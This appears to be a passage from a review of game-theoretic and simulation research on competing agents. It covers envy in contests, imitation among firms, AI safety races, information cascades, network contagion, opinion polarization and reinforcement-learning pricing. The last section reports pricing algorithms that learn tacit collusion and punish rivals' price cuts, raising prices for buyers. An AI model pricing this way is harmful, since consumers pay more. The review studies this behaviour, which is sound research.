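| Contest for 100, total effort: w = 0.5, compared with average | 75 | 95 |
| Contest for 100, total effort: w = 0.5, compared with leader | 75 | 135 |

Ten agents that compare themselves with the winner spend more than the prize is worth. None would gain by dropping out, because it would still compare itself with whoever won. In the market, switching the comparison to the leader changes nothing as long as the sellers are identical, because they all earn the same in equilibrium.

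So envy fades in a large group only if the agents compare themselves with the average, or if no agent stands out. The theory doesn't determine which comparison agents make. Fehr and Schmidt divide by n − 1 so that the weight of inequality does not depend on group size. They describe the choice of reference group as an empirical question. A program that sees a leaderboard seems more likely to compare itself with the leader than one that sees only the group's mean.

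### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can also reach the price-taking outcome without caring about their rivals. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms get there if they copy whichever output earned the most in the last round and occasionally make mistakes. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) explains that this happens because a firm that moves towards the price-taking output earns more than those that do not, even if it earns less than before.

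In the two-firm market, both firms produce 4 and earn 16 until one raises its output to 5 by mistake. It then earns 15 and its rival earns 12. Both earn less than before, but the firm that made the mistake earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it and both earn 10. A second mistake, from 5 to 6, spreads in the same way and brings both profits to zero. The process stops there, because the rival would not copy a further change in either direction. A firm that went on to 7 would lose 7 while its rival lost 6, and a firm that went back to 5 would earn 5 while its rival earned 6. The result holds for any market with two or more firms.

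Selection by survival can do the same. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can sometimes outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit, if this hurts the rivals more. Schaffer calls this spiteful, although the firm need not have a spiteful preference. Ireland (2006) varies how much different players count in determining whether a new strategy displaces the existing one. The results range from the Nash equilibrium to the competitive extreme, both in markets with few sellers and in bidding contests.

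An owner who regularly switches to whichever program made the most money last month is applying a version of Vega-Redondo's rule. Programs chosen this way can look spiteful even if each was built only to earn money. But the owner needs to know what rivals earned, and in many markets only their prices are public.

The result is also less secure if firms can change their rule. Ding and colleagues let them choose between copying and best response, which means producing whatever would have earned the most against the others' last outputs. Suppose two copiers have long been producing 6 each and earning nothing, and one switches to best response. It cuts its output to 3 and earns 9, while the copier earns 18. But the copier's average over its whole history is still close to zero, so if it reviews its rule soon enough, best response looks better. Once both firms use best response, they move to producing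 4 each.

When firms make mistakes less often in choosing a rule than in choosing output, they all end up either copying others and producing the price-taking output or using best response and producing the Nash output. When both mistakes are equally common, copiers can settle at many other outputs. With two firms, none of these is below the Nash output, but with three or more, the range extends down to zero if the output steps are small enough, and can include the output a single owner would choose. Extra firms can therefore widen the range of outcomes here to include higher prices.

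### Racing at the expense of safety

In the contest above, agents improved their chance of winning by putting in more effort. In a technology race, they may be able to do so by taking a risk that everyone shares. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

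A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Despite the name, a firm can have e = 1 without any envy or hostility if it would earn nothing when a rival wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than seeing another team win. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two sides balance at

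s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because teams then differ more in capability and gain less by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To beat a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then also be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ/e before the second team prefers to try to win. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

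These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 2:

| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are unknown or public, adding teams always increases the risk unless it is zero anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect can reverse when capability matters a lot. For μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

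Information is dangerous in this model because it shows teams when the race is close. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but making them public is sometimes safer than keeping them private. For example, with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

### What later race models change

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a team's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the paper's main illustration, this happens above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning.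 Below that level, small cuts in safety improve a team's chances too little to set off a close race, and public information reduces the danger by showing weak teams that they are too far behind to compete.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk, since a losing team may run dangerous tests too. Each side then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, but its rival shares the benefit. If the loser's safety affects the risk as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its capability, the safety level they choose can fall by 45%. The model has only two states, so it does not show how the results change in a larger group.

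A more basic objection is that teams in the original model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The original model leaves out that response.

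*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the firms wait for safety research to catch up, is. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

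Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's progress only after six months, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about what rivals are doing, which lets firms respond to a broken promise and so discourages breaking it. Armstrong and colleagues warn against too much information, but their result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, which reveals how close the race is and may encourage risk.

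Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, returns to the number of competitors. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Gan sets the model so that three labs spend half their computing power on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. These are assumptions from a scenario, so the comparisons tell more than the levels do:

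| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The labs have no envy, so ordinary competition and shared risk are enough to produce a dangerous race. With three labs, the risk would fall to 12% if the prize did not depend on speed, and to 33% if the labs still competed for the prize but each took into account the full danger of its own research.

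The table holds total danger fixed for a given pace of research, so adding labs affects risk only by changing incentives. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down once there are more than three, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms and also finds that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

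The number of labs also affects what one cautious lab can achieve. In Gan's model, rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab gets without winning, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but with five the prize must be more than 15 times as large, or the rivals speed up.

All of these models assume that safety slows development. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that a team may need some safety to build anything that works. If so, the first cuts in safety might save time, but deeper ones would not, and the models overstate how much safety teams would cut.

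In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first finding fits the behaviour of the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the second supports models in which rivals can react. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a competitor that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable.

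## Theory: how copying leads to cascades and opposed camps

In the models below, groups can go wrong even though no agent loses when another does well. Each agent tries to pick the better option or win approval, and the harm comes from how the agents respond to one another's choices.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing one by one between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private signal that may be wrong. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the general odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All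 100 eat at A, although their signals taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the same idea independently, and their basic model is easier to calculate. Agents choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be the better option. Each agent has a private signal that is right with probability p. Agents see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Let p be 2/3, so each signal doubles the odds that the option it favours is better. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

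Agent 1 has only its signal and follows it. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from that choice. If its own signal agrees, it chooses the same option. If not, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal both signals. If they differ, they cancel out and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. If both agents chose A, agent 3 starts with odds of 4 to 1 on A. A signal for B would only cut these to 2 to 1, so agent 3 chooses A whatever its signal. Its choice therefore gives agent 4 no new information, and agent 4 also starts at 4 to 1, as does every later agent. This is an information cascade, and it begins whenever the revealed signals for one option outnumber those for the other by two.

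The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the process starts again. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5. In 98% of cases, a cascade has started by the time ten agents have chosen. Adding more agents after that doesn't reduce the error, so the millionth agent is still wrong one time in five. If 101 agents instead voted according to their own signals, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,700 votes.

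| Accuracy of each signal | One agent alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 67% | 33% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 75% | 25% | 10% | Less than 0.001% |

If each agent alone is right 67% of the time, a vote among five agents is wrong 21% of the time, and a cascade of any length is only slightly more reliable.

The original model settles ties with a coin flip instead, so agent 2 sometimes copies agent 1 by chance. Later agents cannot tell this from a choice based on a second matching signal, and the error rises from 1/5 to 2/7. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this version to compare agents that see only earlier choices with agents that see all earlier signals. Seeing choices brings less than half of the improvement that seeing signals would, and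 almost none of it when signals are weak.

Each agent in a cascade makes the best choice it can for itself, but that choice doesn't reveal its signal to the agents after it. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, and notes that agents might all agree, before learning their place in the queue, to keep the first few from seeing anyone's choice. With p = 2/3, a group of 1,000 agents makes about 200 wrong choices on average. If the first 21 had to choose without seeing one another's choices, the average would fall to about 50.

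A better-informed leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose agent 1's signal is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%. Agent 2 does better to copy agent 1 even when its own signal disagrees, and so does every later agent. The group's error rises from 20% to 32%. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which reduces the influence of senior judges on the others.

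### What breaks a cascade

The odds that A is better stay at 4 to 1 however many agents join the cascade. One public report that favours B, and is no more accurate than a private signal, cuts them to 2 to 1. The next agent with a signal for B then has balanced evidence and follows its signal, even if a million agents before it chose A. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much a few such reports help when signals are 75% accurate. Without any reports, the 1,000th agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. With an average of one report per 1,000 agents, the figure is 86%, and with ten it is 98%. If signals are accurate enough, the mere possibility that the better option has changed can also break a cascade.

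This fragility depends on agents understanding that followers add no information. *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2014) shows that if agents greatly overestimate how much new information others' choices contain, wrong beliefs can become entrenched despite public evidence against them. Once A led by 20 choices, an agent that treated every choice as an independent signal would put the odds in favor of A at about a million to one, and no single report would change its mind. Overrating one's own signal has the opposite effect, because an agent that insists on following its signal reveals it to everyone else.

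The model also assumes a limit on how strong a private signal can be. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, prove that a group can settle on the wrong option if and only if there is such a limit. Suppose there is none, and each signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with probability density 2s if A is better and 2 − 2s if B is better. A signal of 0.01 then favours B by 99 to 1, and lower signals favour it more. When earlier choices put the odds at 4 to 1 on A, an agent still chooses B if its signal is below 0.2. This happens 36% of the time if B is better and 4% of the time if A is better, so later agents learn a lot from a choice of B.

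However, the correction may take a long time. According to the 2021 survey, the average time until the last wrong choice can be infinite, depending on how rare strong signals are. The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular group, because researchers cannot tell from data whether overwhelming signals are extremely rare or never occur.

A choice between two options hides most of what an agent knows. If each agent reported its estimated probability that A is better, later agents could recover every signal and the group would learn the truth. But adding only a few options can make the group learn less. Suppose each agent must state a number for this probability, the penalty is the squared distance from the truth (1 if A is better, 0 if not), and signals are 70% accurate. If only 0 and 1 are available, agent 1 follows its signal and expects a penalty of 0.30. If 1/2 is also available, agent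 1 chooses it whatever its signal, because the penalty is then 0.25 for certain. Every later agent does the same, so the group learns nothing. The long-run error (the square root of the average penalty) is 0.5 with these three options and less than 0.2 with five. If signals are only 51% accurate, however, even 49 options are no better than three.

Trading at a market price can also reveal agents' signals. Suppose the agents trade an asset that pays 1 if A is better and nothing otherwise, and whose price tracks the public odds. After two purchases the price is 0.80. An agent with a signal for A values the asset at 0.89 and buys, while one with a signal for B values it at 0.67 and sells. Every trade reveals a signal, so no cascade starts. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky made this argument in 1998, but they also found that herding can return when traders are uncertain about more than the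 asset's value. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds survive both finer choices and market prices if investors can decide when to act instead of moving in a fixed order. In many settings the popular option costs no more than the others, so prices can't prevent a cascade.

### Three reasons to copy

Agents in a cascade copy because they take earlier choices as evidence. Agents can also benefit from copying itself, for instance when colleagues need compatible software or a group punishes dissent. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) stress that this second kind of conformity becomes more robust as more people join, whereas a cascade is as easy to break after a million followers as after three.

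Popular options can become more popular even when agents infer nothing from others' choices and gain nothing by matching them, because popular options may be easier to find. Suppose two songs start with one recommendation each. Each new agent comes across one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far, and recommends it. The first song's share eventually stabilises, but it is equally likely to do so at any value between 0 and 100%. Two identical groups could therefore end up with opposite favourites even if the songs are equally good.

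An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Agents that copy for information should stop if they learn that the earlier choices were random. Agents that conform for reward should stop when the reward is removed. Popularity feedback should stop when every option is equally visible. The song recommenders were not rewarded for matching, but information and visibility could both have affected their choices.

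### When a small seed spreads

The cascade model has everyone watching the whole queue. In a network, each agent watches only its own contacts, and what matters is whether enough of them have adopted something new. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, derive such a threshold from rewards for matching. An agent using the new behaviour earns a for each contact that also uses it, an agent using the old behaviour earns b for each contact that does the same, and mismatches earn nothing. An agent should therefore switch when the share of its contacts using the new behaviour is at least

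q = b / (a + b)

With a = 3 and b = 2, the threshold is 2/5. In an example with 17 agents, the new behaviour spreads from two initial adopters to five more agents and then stops. If a rises to 4, the threshold falls to 1/3 and the behaviour reaches all 17.

Dense clusters stop a cascade when each agent switches only if at least a share q of its contacts have switched. Easley and Kleinberg define a cluster of density d as a set of agents that each have at least a share d of their contacts inside the set. A behavior spreads from a seed group to the whole network if and only if the rest of the network contains no cluster denser than 1 − q. No agent in such a cluster can be the first to switch, because only its contacts outside the cluster could have switched earlier, and they make up less than q of its contacts. Conversely, if the spread stops early, each agent that has not switched must have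 more than 1 − q of its contacts among the others that have not, so these agents form such a cluster.

This result requires a map of the network. For large random networks, Duncan Watts found a condition that uses only the number of contacts agents have. When adopters are very rare, hardly any agent has two of them among its contacts, so the spread depends on agents that will switch after seeing just one. Watts called these agents vulnerable. As *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains, an agent with k contacts is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/k. A tiny seed can reach a large part of the network only if vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that fills a fixed share of it, a condition set out in *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion*. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the corresponding formula for random networks. The seed can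 spread when

Σ k(k − 1) × ρ(k) × P(k) > z

where P(k) is the share of agents with k contacts, ρ(k) is the proportion of these that are vulnerable and z is the average number of contacts. Roughly, each agent that switches must make more than one other agent switch.

Suppose links form at random and every agent has a threshold of 1/5, so agents with up to five contacts are vulnerable. With four contacts on average, the left side of the condition is 6.9, which is above 4, so a seed can spread. With six contacts on average, it is 5.4, which is below 6, so the seed dies out. Extra contacts protect the group here because a single adopter is a smaller share of each agent's contacts. The condition does not depend on the total number of agents, so one well-placed seed can reach a large share of a group of any size. With enough seeds, adoption can spread even when the condition fails.

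### Why a connected group can stay divided

When a new behaviour stops spreading at the edge of a dense cluster, the group is left with two behaviours. Opinions are harder to explain because they can also grow stronger and move further apart. In the earliest models, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with an average of its own and its contacts' opinions, and a connected group eventually agrees.

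Bounded-confidence models assume that agents listen only to others whose opinions are close enough to their own. Suppose six agents hold the opinions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and each averages all opinions within 0.3 of its own. The first three settle on 0.1 and the other three on 0.9, and neither group listens to the other again. Both groups are now less extreme than their most extreme members were. Averaging can split a population, but it cannot take anyone beyond the most extreme opinions held at the start. Some models add a tendency for agents to move away from very different opinions. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) cites an experiment that found no sign of this tendency in people.

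Disagreement can also last among perfectly rational agents that learn only from one another's choices. Smith and Sørensen (2000) allow agents to have different preferences and find an outcome they call confounded learning. Agents can no longer determine from the mix of past choices which option is better for them, and agents of each type keep splitting between the two options forever.

### Learning from approval

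Banisch and Olbrich explain how moderate agents can become two groups of committed opponents without moving away from anyone or refusing to listen. Each agent keeps two numbers, Q(+1) and Q(−1), which record how well two rival opinions have gone down with its contacts. At each step, the program picks an agent at random. The agent usually expresses the opinion with the higher number, but 10% of the time it tries the other one. One of its contacts, also picked at random, replies with the opinion it currently favours. The speaker's reward r is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they disagree, and the speaker updates only the number for the opinion it expressed:

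new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

This is the same rule the pricing Q-learners use, but without states or future rewards. The learning rate α is usually 0.05. Suppose an agent has Q(+1) = 0.30 and Q(−1) = 0.20, and expresses +1. If its contact disagrees, Q(+1) falls to 0.235. A second disagreement lowers it to 0.173, which is below 0.20, so the agent now favours −1.

The gap between the two numbers measures the agent's conviction. If a share x of its contacts favour +1 and do not change, expressing +1 earns 2x − 1 on average and expressing −1 earns 1 − 2x, so the gap tends towards 4x − 2. With 60% of contacts in favour, it settles around 0.4, and with all of them in favour it reaches the maximum of 2. The contacts' own convictions make no difference, because a reply contains only an opinion, not its strength. Agents that agree will therefore drive one another to full conviction, even if they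 were all barely convinced at first.

In their main example, Banisch and Olbrich placed 100 agents at random in a square and linked each pair separated by less than 0.175 of the square's side length, which left every agent connected to every other through a chain of contacts. The starting numbers were random, so about half the agents favoured each opinion, and supporters of both were scattered throughout. At first, convictions weakened because most agents met approval and disapproval about equally often. After 2,500 steps, or about 25 expressions per agent, neighbours had come to agree and the square had divided into regions. Agents inside a region now met mostly approval, so their convictions grew. By 10,000 steps, the regions held firmly opposed opinions, with less certain agents along the borders. The overall proportion favouring each opinion had hardly changed.

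This outcome depended on clustering. When Banisch and Olbrich linked 200 agents at random, regardless of location, the group reached consensus whenever the network was connected. Spatial networks with the same density of links often stayed divided. With 500 agents and a linking distance between 0.10 and 0.15, nearly all spatial networks were connected, yet nearly all ended in opposed camps. Once the distance was large enough for the regions to merge, the agents usually reached consensus.

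### Which camps last

In this model, agents express opinions in a game that rewards them for matching their contacts. The game is like Easley and Kleinberg's, but both options carry equal rewards, so the threshold is 1/2. Two opposed camps are a Nash equilibrium if every agent has at least half of its contacts in its own camp. For example, an agent with ten contacts in its own camp and one in the other earns an average of 9/11 by keeping its opinion and −9/11 by switching. If the agent at the other end of that link has only two contacts in its own camp, it still earns an average of 1/3 by keeping its opinion. Neither agent gains by switching, even though the link exposes both to disagreement.

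Banisch and Olbrich also calculated how much contact two camps can have and still hold opposite opinions. They took two communities of equal size, in which two agents are linked with probability p if they belong to different communities and 1 − p if they belong to the same one. In very large communities, opposite opinions are stable until p reaches 1/2. In smaller communities they become unstable at a lower p, because an agent is more likely to have most of its links outside its community by chance, and if it switches opinion, others may follow.

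Simulations that began with two fully opposed communities mostly matched this calculation, but communities of 500 reached consensus at a lower p than predicted. The calculation assumes that agents know which opinion is rewarded most, whereas they estimate this from a few recent replies. An agent with 55% of its contacts on its side should have a conviction of about 0.2. With α = 0.05, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 0.23 in either direction, so the agent will often favour the other side for a while. These temporary switches can set off a chain of conversions, and a larger community has more agents who could start one. When Banisch and Olbrich reduced the learning rate in a group of 100, the camps collapsed at a p close to the predicted value. Larger communities therefore have two opposite effects on divided groups, and learning speed affects which is stronger.

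The equilibrium condition identifies which divisions can last, but not how often agents will reach them from a mixed start. Evidence on that comes from the simulations, which mainly use one kind of spatial network.

### What agents gain and whom they hear

The model's results depend on its reward. Agents are always rewarded for agreement and penalised for disagreement, and neither opinion is better than the other. If agents were instead rewarded for any reply, whether it agreed or disagreed, they would come to value both opinions equally and have no reason to side with their neighbours.

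Rewarding accuracy would weaken camps that hold the wrong opinion, but would not necessarily remove them. Suppose +1 is correct, and each time an agent speaks it gains an extra c for expressing +1 and loses c for expressing −1. The agent prefers the correct opinion once more than (1 − c)/2 of its contacts hold it. With c = 0.2, that threshold is 40%, so a wrong camp can last only if at least 60% of each member's contacts are also in the camp. A tightly knit camp would easily meet this condition. For agents to prefer the correct opinion even when all their contacts reject it, c must exceed 1, the value of agreement itself.

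The model also fixes the network in advance and makes all of an agent's contacts equally likely to reply. Agents never seek out those who agree with them, so such a preference cannot explain the camps. If agents can choose their contacts, the starting network matters less. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, let each agent reconnect in every round to the five others whose expressed opinions were closest to its own original view. Echo chambers formed in every mix of language models and agents following a numerical rule, and the reconnection rule produced them rather than the initial network.

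## Simulations: reinforcement learners that set prices

The theorems on pricing reveal little about how an ordinary program will end up setting prices if it starts with no prior knowledge. Simulations can show this, but only for the program and market simulated. Most researchers use the market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020, so their results are at least roughly comparable.

### The standard market

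Each seller offers one product, and buyers choose among the products or buy nothing. Seller i's share of the buyers is

q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / (1 + Σ e^((a − p_j)/μ))

where the sum runs over all sellers, including i. The quality a is 2 for every product, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The number μ measures how much buyers care about differences between products other than price. It is 0.25 here, and at 0 the cheapest seller would take everything. A unit costs 1, so a seller earns (p_i − 1) × q_i per round. With two sellers at the competitive price of 1.47, 6% of buyers go without. At the single-owner price of 1.93, 27% do.

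The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Neither benchmark price is on this list, so a profit index of up to about 0.12 may come from rounding. The programs have no access to the demand formula and receive only their own profit and the last round's prices.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any possible situation for 100,000 rounds. By then the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90, and at the main setting it was 0.85. It fell to 0.16 when the discount factor was 0.35. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than rounding would explain. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices depend on patience and memory, because a seller needs both to be deterred by punishment.

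### The forced price cut

To test directly for punishment, the researchers took pairs of sellers whose strategies had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. Both sellers then returned to their learned strategies. On average, the rival lowered its price in the next round, the first seller kept its own price low too, and both prices recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically costing the seller that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. In about half the sessions, each seller's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's along the price path they had settled on. In the rest, the sellers usually gave up less than 1% of the profit that a best reply would have earned.

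A firm that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be competing rather than punishing the rival. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argues that a price cut is good evidence of punishment only if it reduces the punisher's own short-term profit.

In the sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the demand formula puts the most profitable one-round cut at about 1.60. The rival responded to that cut by charging about 1.54. A seller that maximised only its current profit would have charged 1.53, so this response looks no harsher than ordinary competition. But the rival also went to about 1.54 after much smaller cuts. If the first seller had cut its price by only one step, the response that maximised current profit would have been 1.59, so in that case the rival's response did include some punishment. The stronger evidence of collusion is that the sellers then returned to 1.78,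 whereas two short-sighted sellers would have drifted down to 1.47.

### Slow learners and other learners

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, sessions took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. With hourly repricing, that would take 97 years. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, calculates that settling would take more than three years even at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed.

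Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs before using them. They tested the second idea by pairing trained sellers with rivals they had not trained with. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The sellers had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival, but the training gave them a head start with new ones.

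Other critics doubt that a different algorithm would produce the same result. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin used simulations of firms that trade stored electricity to argue that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed the update rule. They replaced standard Q-learners, which they call asynchronous, with synchronous learners that update the estimate for every price in every round, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's fix for coupling. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), this makes learning much faster and usually brings prices down to the competitive level.

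Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the asynchronous learners in the work they are answering explored mechanically. They argue that asynchronous learners which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. This defends the original finding but does not extend it to synchronous learners. Whether the finding applies in practice then depends on whether sellers know enough about demand to work out what other prices would have earned, and many probably do not.

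Frick relays an argument by Arnoud den Boer and colleagues that a firm's choice of algorithm is itself a strategic decision. If rivals can exploit a Q-learner while it trains, a firm might choose a different algorithm.

A round robin that Bichler and colleagues ran in 2026 gives an idea of how algorithms other than the tabular Q-learner would behave. It included seven such algorithms, ranging from simple rules that learn only from their own profit to ones that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Each of the 28 pairings ran ten times.

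Most pairings in this winner-takes-all market ended in the competitive region, with three exceptions. On a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed), two copies of UCB finished with prices at 0.93. UCB against PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts its strategy towards higher cumulative reward, finished at 0.25. PPO stayed at 0.46 against a learner that always chose the best reply to a weighted average of its rival's recent prices. In all three cases the sellers could have gained substantially by changing their prices, so these were not equilibria. PPO's other five pairings became competitive, which suggests that pursuing long-run profit is not enough to keep prices high.

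Frick got a different result with PPO. In the standard market, PPO reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 rounds, but by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Bichler and colleagues found that PPO moved towards the competitive price even when products were differentiated. The results may depend on how each researcher configured the algorithm, which is a reason not to give much weight to an algorithm's name alone.

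The objection that collusion takes too long to learn also applies to the reassuring results, in which learners reach competitive prices. When both learners in the round robin relied on profit feedback alone, they needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach those prices. At one price change per hour, 10 million rounds would take more than 1,100 years.

### More sellers in one market

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. With more sellers, punishments were longer and generally harsher. The sellers explored for the same amount of time even though their tables were much larger, so they visited each cell far less often. When they let three sellers explore more and lowered the learning rate to match, the index rose to nearly 0.75, which shows that some of the decline occurred because the sellers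 had not learned enough.

Deep Q-networks avoid a table that grows with each added seller. They use a neural network to estimate the value of every price from the last round's prices, so each observation also improves the estimates for similar situations. Hettich's network for two sellers has about 1,650 parameters. The same design for ten sellers would need about 1,900, whereas a table would need 8.6 trillion cells.

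With two sellers, Hettich's networks began to raise prices after 20,000 rounds. Collusion weakened as he added sellers and disappeared by the time there were seven. However, it seemed possible again even in large markets when he redesigned the market description given to each network, based on how the algorithm learns, so seven sellers may not be a natural limit.

*Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2024) used the same market with a different version of the algorithm. After 500,000 rounds of training, the average profit index was 0.96 with two sellers and close to 1 with three. With four, the results varied widely, and about 20% of runs ended near the competitive price and about 10% near the single-owner price. With five, most runs were close to competitive, and fewer than 10% had an index above 0.25. The five-seller average stayed below 0.2 for every combination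 of learning rate and exploration tested.

The four-seller result shows that an average can reveal very little. Siegieda, who applied cluster analysis to Q-learning runs, likewise criticizes earlier work for combining markets that behave quite differently into a single average.

Frick tried a more recent method, soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and a second chooses a price. It can set any price within a range, and it explores more where its estimates are uncertain. Two sellers finished training in 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years if prices change hourly. Across 100 runs, the final profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Forced price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of tests.

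Both numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Two sellers picking prices at random from the permitted range would score about 0.40, which is higher than the average run's final score. And 41% of the cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level. A seller at the competitive price has nothing to gain from a cut, so passing this test alone does not show that punishment supports a high price. Frick's better evidence comes from the runs that passed the test at the end, in which one round of punishment was followed by a gradual return. In the runs that failed, the gain from cutting was typically only hundredths of a percent.

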